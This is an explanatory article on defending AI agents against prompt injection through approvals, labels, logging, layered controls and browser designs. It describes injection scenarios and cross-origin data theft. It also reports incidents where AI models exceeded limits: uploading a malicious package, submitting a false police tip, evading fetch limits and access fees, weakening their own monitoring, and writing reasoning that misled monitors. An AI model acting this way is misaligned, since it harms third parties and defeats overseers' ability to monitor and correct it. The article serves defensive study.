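The two measures show how much endorsement saves when a user asks an agent to carry out a ten-item to-do list from an untrusted email. Each item requires a consequential action, and the planner must read the list before acting. There are two ways to proceed.

- **Approve each action.** The planner opens the email, which taints its context. All ten calls then break the policy that requires a trusted context, so the user has to approve ten times.
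- **Endorse the email.** The user vouches for the email before the planner opens it, and the software relabels it as trusted. All ten calls can then go ahead after one intervention.

With endorsement, the completed task counts towards TCR@1. Without it, the task counts only once *k* reaches 10.

Asking for endorsement can also interrupt the user unnecessarily. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. The agent has to read untrusted text, but then only needs to reply to the user. It opened the text without asking for endorsement and finished the task with no interventions.

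A whole email is harder to check than a single action, but people may give it more attention. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may have rejected many of those plans because they wanted the work done differently, so the figures do not show that people would notice a malicious item in a list.

Kolluri and colleagues ask the user to approve each disclosure of secret data separately, rather than offering a similar blanket permission, because whether an agent may disclose something depends heavily on the situation.

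### Planning to need fewer approvals

Kolluri and colleagues built these choices into PRUDENTIA, the version of FIDES whose planner is given the labels and policies. An ordinary FIDES planner lacks this information, so it can break policies unnecessarily. Before opening hidden text, PRUDENTIA's planner must justify doing so and list the calls it expects to make next. It then decides whether to ask for endorsement.

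The software that enforces the policies is unchanged. If the planner chooses badly, the user may face extra prompts or the task may fail, but the planner cannot grant itself permission.

The table compares four agents on AgentDojo. "Ask every time" is an agent without labels that needs approval for every consequential action. "Basic labels" is the same agent with label checks added.

| Model | Measure | Ask every time | Basic labels | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
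|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HITL load | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | TCR@0 | 28.0% | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| o3-mini | HITL load | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o3-mini | TCR@0 | 24.3% | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| o4-mini | HITL load | 48.6 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| o4-mini | TCR@0 | 32.8% | 42.5% | 53.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | HITL load | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5 | TCR@0 | 35.1% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |

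Adding basic labels reduced interventions by a factor of up to 1.5 without changing how many tasks the agent could complete with unlimited approvals. In Kolluri and colleagues' main results, which use o3-mini and o4-mini, PRUDENTIA reduced interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES and completed up to 9 percentage points more tasks without help. The gains were larger with GPT-5, where interventions fell from 41.3 to 7.3 and unaided completion rose by nearly 16 percentage points.

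With GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, PRUDENTIA needed more interventions than FIDES and completed fewer tasks without any (TCR@0). FIDES needed fewer interventions partly because it completed fewer tasks overall (56.3% against 61.4%), but that does not explain its higher TCR@0. PRUDENTIA's planner evidently needs a model that can reason about the policies. PRUDENTIA also costs more to run with GPT-4o, at 3.9 to 6.3 US cents per task depending on the setting, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES.

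On the WASP benchmark, PRUDENTIA needed no human interventions. The agent that asked for approval before every consequential action averaged between 1.0 and 3.7 interventions, because even a click counted as consequential. FIDES did about as well as PRUDENTIA, so the result is mainly due to hiding untrusted text rather than to PRUDENTIA's planning.

The AgentDojo comparison assumes that a person would recognise and refuse every consequential call caused by an injection. Kolluri and colleagues counted interventions on tasks without attacks and did not test real reviewers. Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so a call that fails the label check could still do harm if a tired user approves it. The labels determine when the software asks for approval, so an attacker cannot prevent it from asking but might influence what the user sees in the approval prompt.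 Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the prompt show the data's labels and origin, but leave its design for future work.

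## Making plans and actions observable

An approval prompt can show a reviewer that an attachment came from raw invoice rows only if software tracked the files as the agent worked. Google's third principle calls for this kind of record-keeping throughout an agent's work.

Díaz and colleagues want the software to log the inputs an agent receives, the tools it calls, the parameters it passes to them, the outputs it produces and, ideally, the model's intermediate reasoning. Developers need such logs to find faults, and security staff need them to investigate incidents. Users need something simpler, such as the work log that Google's Chrome browser displays. Díaz and colleagues suggest showing users which data sources the agent consulted and what it intends to do, especially before a complex or risky operation. If an agent works while its user is away, a record may be the user's only way to find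 out what it did.

### Describing actions before they run

Díaz and colleagues also want developers to describe each action in advance, including whether it only reads data or changes something, and whether it handles sensitive data. For the email agent, the descriptions might look like this:

| Tool | Changes anything? | Can send data out? | Handles private data? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
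| Search mailbox | No | No | Yes | Nothing to reverse |
| Save draft | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send email | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Open web page | No | Yes | Possibly | No |

The policy engine needs these descriptions because a tool call contains only the tool's name and arguments. A name like "sync_contacts" doesn't show whether the tool changes the address book. Descriptions let a company write one rule, such as "ask the user before any irreversible action that sends out private data", instead of a separate rule for each tool. The engine can then apply that rule to every tool that fits, including tools the company adds later.

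Even a read-only action, such as opening a web page, can leak a secret, so the table has a separate column for sending data out. Some tools, such as a shell, are too general to describe usefully. A description is also only as reliable as whoever wrote it. OpenAI advises companies to record the expected effect of every approved tool. Reviewers can then compare that record with what the tool does.

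### A sample record

OpenAI's guide for companies lists the minimum that a company should collect about an agent's actions:

- who started the work, which agent did it and for which task
- the relevant context and policy, with sensitive content removed or kept to a minimum
- the tool action and its destination
- any approvals required and the decision to allow or block the action
- the result and its material effect
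- links to the company's other security logs

The aim is to connect a person to an agent, a task, an action and an effect. A task token can identify the person, the agent and the task.

In the running example, suppose the policy lets this task send mail only to the manager. The model reads the stranger's email and tries to forward a private message. The policy engine blocks that call, and the model then sends the summary. With invented details, the two records might be:

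| Field | Attempted forward | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:14:07 | 09:14:21 |
| Started by | The user, through the company login | The user, through the company login |
| Agent and task | Mail assistant, task 4127 | Mail assistant, task 4127 |
| Context | Had read messages 881, 882 and 884 (884 from an outside sender) | Same |
| Policy | Send mail only to the manager | Same |
| Action and destination | Send email to an outside address | Send email to the manager |
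| Approval | Not requested | Not required |
| Decision | Blocked: recipient not allowed | Allowed |
| Result and effect | Nothing sent | Message 903 delivered |
| Related logs | Gateway entry 55210 | Gateway entry 55214 |

OpenAI wants responders to be able to tell an unsafe attempt that the controls blocked from an unauthorised effect that went through. Here they can see at once that the private message never left. They can then open message 884, find the injection and check whether any other agent has read the same email.

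The second record also deserves attention, even though the policy allowed the action, because the model wrote the summary after reading message 884.

### Gateway, endpoint and harness logs

A company usually has to assemble such a record from several logs. OpenAI describes three sources.

The access gateway is the checkpoint for requests to other services. Its log shows which action the agent attempted and with what authority. The endpoint is the machine the agent runs on, and its log helps establish the state of the agent and its software at the time. The harness, which runs the agent loop, can log which credentials the agent used and for what purpose. If a second model authorises requests, the harness log can also show why that model approved a request.

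In the email example, the gateway log would show the blocked forward but not why the model attempted it. The harness log would show that the model made the request just after reading message 884. If the agent had instead run a script that sent the message over its own network connection, the gateway might have no entry, and the only trace might be in the endpoint log.

A company that uses an agent run by an outside provider may not hold all three logs. OpenAI advises security teams to find out what evidence the provider can supply.

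### Stopping a task and revoking its credentials

Someone who discovers a misbehaving agent has to stop the task and revoke its credentials separately. The token may still work after the task stops, because the mail service may accept any valid token without checking whether the program that obtained it is still running. If the email agent had passed its token to a second agent, the second agent could keep sending mail until the token expired.

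Revoking the token makes the mail service refuse new requests, but the model is still running and may hold credentials for other services. The mail service may also finish work it has already accepted, such as exporting the mailbox or sending a scheduled message.

A response to the email attack might therefore go as follows:

1. Stop the task, along with any tasks it started.
2. Revoke the credentials involved. OpenAI recommends revoking as little as will contain the problem, so that unrelated work can continue.
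3. Cancel anything the agent left queued in other services.
4. Check whether any data got out, since neither stopping nor revoking can recall an email.

Software can carry out some of these steps faster than people can. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to narrow containment measures that each company has approved beforehand, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people. It also tells companies to run drills before they give agents broad autonomy, including drills for a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

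### Programs, intentions and written reasoning

Google wants an agent's planning to be observable as well as its actions, but developers may mean quite different things by a "plan".

CaMeL fixes the agent's plan in advance as a program, so a reviewer who reads it knows every tool call the agent could make, but not which branches the program will take or what values it will use.

Other agents state an intention, such as "I will summarise three emails and send the summary to Mike in accounts". The user may notice that this is the wrong Mike and stop the agent in time. But the statement doesn't restrict the agent, which could still do something else. To make it binding, software would have to check every later tool call against it.

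Models also produce written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, while working towards an action. This is what Díaz and colleagues mean by intermediate reasoning steps. It can help explain a choice that makes no sense from the tool calls alone. Like a stated intention, it doesn't bind the agent, and it may not give the real reason for an action.

### How far written reasoning can be trusted

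In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic initially took this at face value and, in July, described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what it said.

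Anthropic tested the model's explanation in several ways:

- **Changing the evidence.** Researchers reran the model from chosen points in the incident, after editing what it saw to make the internet look more obviously real. If belief in a simulation was driving the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less likely. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not change meaningfully. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
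- **Removing the context.** They showed individual tool results to separate copies of the same model. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.
- **Asking questions afterwards.** The model was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer.
- **Examining internal activity.** This gave weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

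Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing. Its belief that it was in a simulation may still have mattered, because unambiguous evidence did make it stop. The experiments concern a single run of a task in which the model had instructions to attack a target, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

Written reasoning was more informative in another of the incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly noted that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. From this reasoning, investigators could identify the assumption that affected whether the model went ahead with the attack. It did so much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

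Misleading reasoning can also cause errors in software that relies on it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a task and look for sabotage or reckless behaviour. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A company therefore has good reason to log written reasoning, but should check it against the tool calls and their effects.

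### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, filling in a form to indicate that it might have information about the case. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

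The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself noticed the incident only after two months.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this kind of behaviour, in which Claude submits a sensitive form on a real website when it should not. It also describes cases in which Claude:

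- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- got around a token or fee that restricted access to data
- used URL-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

A deliberate search can miss an incident if it leaves out relevant records. After the cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search left out another set in which Claude also had internet access, and one of those transcripts contained an incident from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses. Claude reviewed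 the flagged transcripts and found the four incidents already known and no others as serious.

In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Representative Casar, a member of the US Congress, asks whether anyone collected network logs during those tests and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. A company could usefully ask the same about its own agents, because a log that nobody reviews can only help explain an incident after it happens.

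Detection can prevent harm only if it happens before the action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier might not have stopped the police tip, because the model's job already involved using real websites. A rule requiring approval before an agent submits any form would have suited this case better, if the software could recognise which click submits one. Anthropic chose a blunter measure and cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations.

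### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. An agent must therefore have no authority over its logs or the software that writes them, just as a reference monitor must be tamper-proof.

The agent's credentials should not allow it to edit or delete log entries, or to change what the software records. The harness can send each entry to a separate service that accepts new entries but refuses changes to old ones. OpenAI's guide lists tampering with controls and audit evidence among the failures companies should test for.

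The chained fingerprints that Rajagopalan and Rao use would expose a later edit to the history, but not an action that nobody logged. Separate gateway and endpoint logs help reveal these omissions. If the gateway log contains an email that the harness log lacks, investigators know that the harness log is incomplete.

### What logging costs in privacy

A complete log of the email agent's work would contain every message it read. Security staff could then read private mail that they are not allowed to open in the mailbox, including mail from people who never agreed to let an agent process it. An attacker could also steal all of this mail from one place. Díaz and colleagues want the software to protect sensitive data within logs, and OpenAI advises against collecting content indiscriminately.

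The sample record limits this problem by storing message numbers instead of text. It still shows who started the task, what the agent tried to do and whether it succeeded. But if the user deletes message 884, investigators may never find out what instructions the injection contained. A company could keep encrypted copies of such messages for a few weeks and let staff open them only during an investigation. It would have to choose how long to keep them, and two weeks would not have been enough for an incident that took two months to notice.

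If another agent reviews the logs, people read less private mail, but OpenAI warns that companies must make sure the review itself doesn't leak data. A reviewing agent that reads the full text of message 884 also reads the stranger's instructions, so it needs the same protections as the agent it reviews.

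## Combining deterministic and reasoning-based layers

Every control described so far fails in some cases. A spending limit applies whether or not a purchase makes sense, an attacker can reword an injection until a guard model misses it, and tired users approve dangerous commands. Díaz and colleagues therefore layer the controls, so that one can stop what another lets through. Security engineers call this defence in depth.

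In Google's hybrid approach, fixed rules limit the worst-case harm. If a policy engine blocks purchases above $500, no single purchase can exceed that sum, even when an attacker dictates everything the model writes. Models evaluate the context of actions within those limits. A guard model might flag a $60 gift card as unrelated to a request for printer paper, although the spending limit would allow it. Díaz and colleagues consider models inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions because models can fail unpredictably.

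Continuous testing covers both layers, because a change to either can introduce a vulnerability. Developers may add a tool without writing a rule to govern it, or an attack that failed against a model may succeed after the model is retrained. Google combines automated tests and red teams with user feedback and security reviews.

### How miss rates combine

Suppose 10,000 attacks reach an agent with two layers, either of which can stop an attack. The first misses 5% of them, and the second, tested alone, misses 10%. The share that gets past both is

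*P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)*

The first layer lets 500 of 10,000 attacks through. If the two layers fail independently, the second misses 10% of those 500, so 50 attacks succeed, or 0.5% of the total. If every attack that gets past the first layer also gets past the second, all 500 succeed, and the combined miss rate is 5%, the same as with the first layer alone. If the second layer misses half of the 500, the combined rate is 2.5%.

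Layers that share a weakness tend to fail together. Two guard models built on the same language model may misclassify the same sentence. A guard model and a spending limit share fewer weaknesses, because the limit doesn't depend on wording, but an instruction to buy an overpriced $90 cable could still pass both if the limit is above $90.

Even if the two layers fail independently, combining them protects less than the 0.5% suggests, because that figure covers only a fixed collection of attacks. An attacker who finds one of the 50 that beat both layers can send it to thousands of people.

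### A shopping task in Chrome

Google's Chrome browser has an agent, called auto browse, that uses both kinds of layer. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes the design. Google launched the agent on 28 January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026).

Much of the design concerns origins. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address, and usually corresponds to one website. Suppose a user asks the agent to find a lasagne recipe and order the ingredients from a supermarket. A stranger has posted a comment under the recipe with instructions for the agent to open the user's webmail and paste the latest message into a reply.

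1. The planner, a Gemini model, proposes opening a recipe site and a supermarket site. Before Chrome adds either origin, a gating function decides whether it is relevant to the task. In the full design, the recipe site joins a read-only set, whose pages the agent may read. The supermarket joins a read-writable set, where the agent may also click and type.
2. The planner could leak private data by writing it into a web address. A fixed check therefore restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones.
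3. Chrome hides any embedded frame, such as an advert, whose origin is not in the sets. The stranger's comment belongs to the recipe page itself, so it reaches the planner. Google uses spotlighting and training on known attacks to make the planner less likely to obey it.
4. An injection classifier scans the page while the planner works. If it flags the comment, Chrome prevents actions based on it.
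5. If the classifier misses the comment and the planner obeys, the planner proposes opening the webmail site. The gating function should reject that site as irrelevant to buying groceries.
6. A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, checks every proposed action against the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content, so the comment cannot address it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planner gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, it can return control to the user.
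7. The agent asks the user before Chrome signs in to the supermarket with a saved password, which the model cannot read directly. At checkout, it tries to pause for permission or asks the user to complete the order.
8. A work log shows each step as it happens, and the user can pause the task or take over.

| Part | Type | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Model-based | The model ignoring instructions in web pages |
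| Origin sets | Mixed | A model choosing the right sites, and the browser enforcing that choice |
| Address check | Deterministic | An accurate record of which addresses are public |
| Injection classifier | Model-based | The model recognising the attack |
| Alignment critic | Model-based | The metadata revealing that an action does not fit the task |
| Confirmations | Mixed | A fixed list for banking and medical sites, model-based checks for other sensitive actions, and an attentive user |
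| Work log | Mixed | The agent reporting its steps, and the user reading them |

A variant of the critic model decides which sites belong in the origin sets, so the boundary depends on a model's judgement. The browser can guarantee that the agent stays within the approved sites, but the model can misjudge which sites a task needs. Keeping web content away from the model makes it harder to manipulate, but doesn't prevent it from making these mistakes.

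Google's first version was also simpler than the full design. It tracked only the read-writable set, so the agent could act on any site it was allowed to read, including the recipe site in the grocery example. The stranger could then use the comment to ask the agent to post the user's delivery address there, and the origin gate would not block this because the agent would not need access to a new site. The critic might still reject the action.

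*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) again describes a limit on which origins the agent can use. It does not mention a separate read-only set, so it is unclear whether Google has added one. It also describes controls for companies. Their rules against data leaks can apply to the agent's actions as well as the employee's, and the agent cannot open data that the employee is not authorised to see. Chrome's history also marks pages that the agent opened in the background.

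The critic can miss some attacks because it receives so little information. If a fake review causes the planner to choose an overpriced cheese, the proposed action is still to add cheese to a supermarket basket. That fits the task, so the critic would probably approve it, and the user would have to notice the price at checkout.

Google tests the layers together by running automated attacks from malicious sites in a sandbox. Researchers write the initial attacks and language models generate variations. Google prioritises attacks that could reach many people, through social media posts or adverts, and those that could cause lasting harm, such as stolen credentials. It also pays outsiders up to $20,000 for demonstrating a breach of the agent's security boundaries. Parker gives no success rates for the automated attacks or the outsiders' attempts, so readers cannot calculate how often an attack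 gets through every layer.

### Browser agents and the same-origin policy

Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading another site's pages. A malicious page therefore cannot read the user's bank balance, even if the bank's site is open in another tab. An agent can carry data between sites without violating this policy, by reading one site and typing what it read into another.

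In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with AI agents in January and February 2026 and found little consistency in what the agents could do. In four of the seven, the agent could read frames from a different origin than the surrounding page. Others withheld all frames from the agent, and some agents could not act on web pages at all.

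Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a complete cross-origin data theft in one browser, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. The other three browsers, including Chrome, met the conditions for such an attack but refused the researchers' simple injections, and the researchers did not try to develop sophisticated ones. They conclude that the same-origin policy in these browsers is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

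Chrome's full design would hide unrelated sites' frames from the agent, but in these tests the agent read them. The first version of the origin gate is simpler than the full design, which may explain the difference. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found it unclear how Chrome decides that an origin is relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious input.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, later measured how often agents carry private data from one site to another. They built imitation websites and planted injections asking for private data the agent had read earlier. They did not test Chrome, but attacks on ChatGPT Atlas succeeded in 99 of 150 runs.

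The open-source browser BrowserOS also leaked data without any attack. When a user asked it to summarise a page and write the summary in a text box on the same page, it included private text from an embedded frame every time. An injection detector cannot prevent this leak, because the page and frame contain no injection. The agent did not leak data when it visited the page and the framed site separately, again with no injection.

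Wang and colleagues also tried five injection detectors on the pages that received the data. None had low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. One missed at most 1% of malicious pages of each type but flagged between 6% and 44% of clean ones. A browser that stopped the agent whenever this detector raised an alarm would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

### When a model writes the rules

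In Chrome's origin gate, a model supplies part of a deterministic control. In other systems, including Progent and Conseca, a model writes the whole policy and ordinary software enforces it. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca as an alternative to policies that people write in advance.

Conseca's policy model reads the user's request and other trusted context, then lists the actions that suit the task. Software blocks everything else. In the running example, the policy might allow the agent to search for project emails and write to the manager. The stranger's email cannot change this policy because the policy model never reads it. The model also writes a reason for each rule so experts can check the policy.

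The software still gives the same verdict on the same tool call under the same policy, but nothing guarantees that the policy is right. If the model writes "allow email to anyone", the software will enforce it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Conseca's guarantee assumes the policy model is safe. The paper also argues that an injected planner could anticipate the policy and combine actions that each look harmless into something harmful.

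Conseca's policy model cannot write a precise policy for "do what Alice asks in her email" because it never reads the email. Progent's policy model can propose changes during the task, but any change that widens the agent's permissions needs approval. A company could protect either system from an overly permissive initial policy by adding a human-written limit on permissions that no model can raise.

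### When a model judges the inputs

A model can also support a fixed policy by identifying which data matters to an action. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to lessen the main drawback of information-flow control, which is that one untrusted email taints everything the agent does afterwards. The system starts with trust and secrecy labels on each passage in the agent's history.

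1. A screener reads the history and selects the passages that matter to the agent's next step. It can be a second language model or a small network trained on attention scores, which estimate how strongly each passage influences a model's output.
2. Ordinary software joins the labels of the selected passages.
3. The software hides every passage whose label does not fit within the joined label.
4. The agent's model requests a tool call based on the remaining text. If the joined label breaks the policy for that call, the software asks the user.

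Suppose a company labels mail from its own staff as trusted, and the agent has read one email from a colleague and one from the stranger. If the screener selects only the colleague's email, RTBAS hides the stranger's, and the agent can send its summary to the manager without asking the user. If the screener selects both, the context is untrusted and the user must approve the message.

The screener can therefore make mistakes without letting the stranger's instructions through unchecked. Leaving out a relevant email produces a poorer summary, and including an irrelevant one causes an unnecessary prompt. Tolerating such mistakes matters because the trained network chose correctly only 81% of the time on test data. Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS stopped every targeted attack on AgentDojo and reduced task completion under attack by only 2%.

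RTBAS states that the screener's mistakes cannot compromise security, but the stranger may still have some influence. The screener reads the stranger's email when it selects which text the agent will see. An injection in that email might cause it to omit a private note saying that the manager has left the project. RTBAS could then hide the note and treat the agent's email to the manager as trusted, even though the stranger's text had influenced it.

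SOPGuard, the defence Wang and colleagues built for BrowserOS, uses a model's judgement in a riskier way. The browser labels everything the agent reads with its origin. When the agent writes new text, its own model works out which earlier data the text came from. Fixed code then compares those origins with the site about to receive the text and, if they differ, asks the user whether to send it. SOPGuard doesn't hide any data from the agent, so if the model overlooks a source, private data can leave without the user being asked.

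SOPGuard reduced violations to zero in the main tests, and attacks designed to mislead its labelling succeeded only slightly more often. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible and that weaker models label less accurately.

| System | What the model decides | Reads untrusted text when deciding? | What a mistake can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | The policy for the task | No | Harmful actions allowed, or useful ones blocked |
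| Progent | Changes to the policy | Yes | Useful actions blocked; wider permissions need approval |
| Chrome's origin gate | Which sites are relevant | No | Access to a site the task does not need |
| RTBAS | Which passages matter | Yes | Missing information or extra prompts |
| SOPGuard | Where new text came from | Yes | An unnoticed leak, or extra prompts |

### Advisory checks as the only protection

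OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks in its guide for companies. An enforced control can block an unapproved destination or a payment above a threshold. An advisory check, such as a model that reviews a plan, can point out ambiguity and recommend human review. According to the guide, a company needs more than advisory checks to prevent an effect that must never happen automatically.

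The rule leaves each company to decide which effects matter enough to need a fixed limit. A badly worded draft may not, because someone can correct it before sending it, but a large payment usually does. A model can still review the payment, as long as a fixed limit applies if the model gets it wrong.

Chrome's confirmation before a purchase appears to break this rule in some cases. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before sensitive actions, and compares this check to Google's other safety classifiers. Suppose the user is already signed in to an ordinary shop that has their card details saved. If the classifier does not recognise the order button, the critic may approve the click because the user asked for an order. No fixed check that Parker describes would then stop the agent from buying the wrong item. A spending limit on the card would cap the loss.

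Berschadski makes a stronger claim about this protection, writing that Chrome requires human approval before any high-stakes action, but he does not explain how Chrome recognises such actions. If it relies on a classifier, approval is required only when the classifier identifies the action as high-stakes.

Claude Code's auto mode raises a similar problem, because it replaces most permission prompts with a classifier. If a developer runs it without a sandbox or fixed rules, the classifier may be all that prevents a dangerous command. In Anthropic's test, the classifier did far better than people but still missed some commands, so it is not enough on its own to prevent an effect that must never happen automatically.

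OpenAI's guide also recommends "guardian agents", which evaluate and authorise another agent's requests for access. These agents are compatible with the rule only if fixed limits restrict what they can approve.

### What each control added on open-weight models

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, November 2026) compared several layers on the same 13 tasks. The agents could read files and email, and could send messages, run commands or change settings on industrial equipment. The researchers ran two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, through 156 attacks and 78 ordinary tasks for each defence. Ordinary code checked whether the attacker had achieved their goal.

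The fixed controls ranged from a list of allowed tools to task-specific permissions, which allow only actions the user's request authorises and restrict where confidential data may go. The combined defence used task-specific permissions, spotlighting and a detector.

| Defence | Attacks succeeded, 1.5B | Attacks succeeded, 7B | Ordinary tasks completed, 1.5B | Ordinary tasks completed, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
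| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% | 59% | 100% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 42% | 40% | 54% | 100% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Simple argument checks | 10% | 21% | 73% | 100% |
| Stricter argument checks | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Task-specific permissions | 1% | 8% | 71% | 99% |
| Combined defence | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

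How well the model-based defences worked depended heavily on the model. A warning in the prompt made no measurable difference on the smaller model but cut the attack success rate on the larger one from 86% to 55%. Spotlighting with a detector stopped every attack on the larger model, but these were fixed attacks that nobody had adapted to the detector.

Task-specific permissions stopped most attacks, even though the models kept trying to follow the injected instructions. The larger model proposed the attacker's action in 84% of attacks, but only 8% succeeded. Every success came from the same task, in which the agent had permission to write a pressure report and the injection made it write a false one. The permissions also helped the smaller model complete more ordinary tasks, because they blocked unauthorised actions that it attempted even when it wasn't under attack.

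Part of this success comes from the test's design, because the permissions exactly matched the actions that the scoring code counted as authorised. A company writing its own permissions would make mistakes that this test could not reveal.

The simple and stricter argument checks performed almost identically because the attacks did not exploit the difference between them. A separate test used 33 variants that disguised harmful arguments, for example with misleading web addresses or file paths. The allowed-tool list would have let through 27, the simple checks 18, the stricter checks 6 and the task-specific permissions 1.

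Aljumaily and colleagues tested human approval and taint tracking only in simulation. They assumed a compromised model that obeys every injection and tries every variant, and rated the resulting harm from 0 to 10. Task-specific permissions alone held average harm to 0.69 and prevented all severe actions. Adding human approval for severe actions changed nothing, because the permissions had already blocked them. Asking a person to review lesser actions after the agent had read untrusted data reduced average harm to 0.26, but required about one approval request for every two ordinary tasks.

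Without any fixed permissions, the compromised model kept sending requests until the simulated reviewer made a mistake, and severe harm followed in every run. Allowing only one approval request per run reduced severe harm to 17% of runs. The simulation assumed that a fresh reviewer catches 90% of bad requests, but Anthropic's testers caught far fewer, so real reviewers might do worse.

The simulation also shows why a combined miss rate can mislead. Against single attempts, adding spotlighting and a detector to task-specific permissions reduced successful attacks from 3.9% to 0.3%. Against the compromised model, the rate stayed at 23.1%, because that model ignored spotlighting and the detector no longer helped.

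An attempt to reduce the reviewer's workload made two layers fail together. In a version with the stricter argument checks, the researchers removed routine approval for some severe actions and relied on taint tracking to request it when needed. When they switched taint tracking off, severe actions rose from 1.5% to 7.7% of attacks because nothing triggered those approval requests. In the version that kept routine approval, the rate stayed at 1.7%.

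## How the published frameworks compare

Aljumaily and colleagues compared layers of defence by running them all on the same tasks. Companies have no such comparison for the frameworks they are likely to read when they design or buy an agent. These frameworks have much in common, but they were written for different purposes, and some do not describe a design.

### What kind of document each one is

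Willison quotes Google's description of its May 2025 paper as an "aspirational framework". In it, Díaz and colleagues set out principles, two layers of defence and questions for developers to ask about their own agents, but leave the technical detail to a longer paper.

Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025, is a design rule that developers can apply before they write any code. The design-patterns paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is an engineering catalogue of six patterns, which it applies to ten imagined products, from a file assistant to a medical chatbot. For most of them, it starts with an insecure design, then describes safer ones, what the user loses with each and which attacks remain.

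OpenAI wrote its August 2026 guide for heads of security and others who introduce agents into companies. It covers buying, configuring and supervising agents, and ends with a checklist.

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OpenAI cites, lists risks, which helps a team decide what to test but not how to build an agent. According to the compliance software company Sprinto, OWASP also coined the term "least agency", which extends least privilege to what each tool may do, how often and where. OpenAI's guide has its own list of eight kinds of failure, including poisoned memory and runaway execution, in which an agent's repeated actions disrupt services or run up costs.

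NIST's document on agent security, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), summarises responses to a NIST request for information and imposes no requirements. NIST issued the request, *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), in January 2026, separately from its work on agent identity. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that these threats hold back adoption. They also agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

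The Technology Policy Institute reports that respondents used their filings to ask NIST to extend its existing security documents instead of writing a separate framework for agents. It also reports that Perplexity, CrowdStrike, Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum considered defences inside the model insufficient and argued for at least one deterministic layer.

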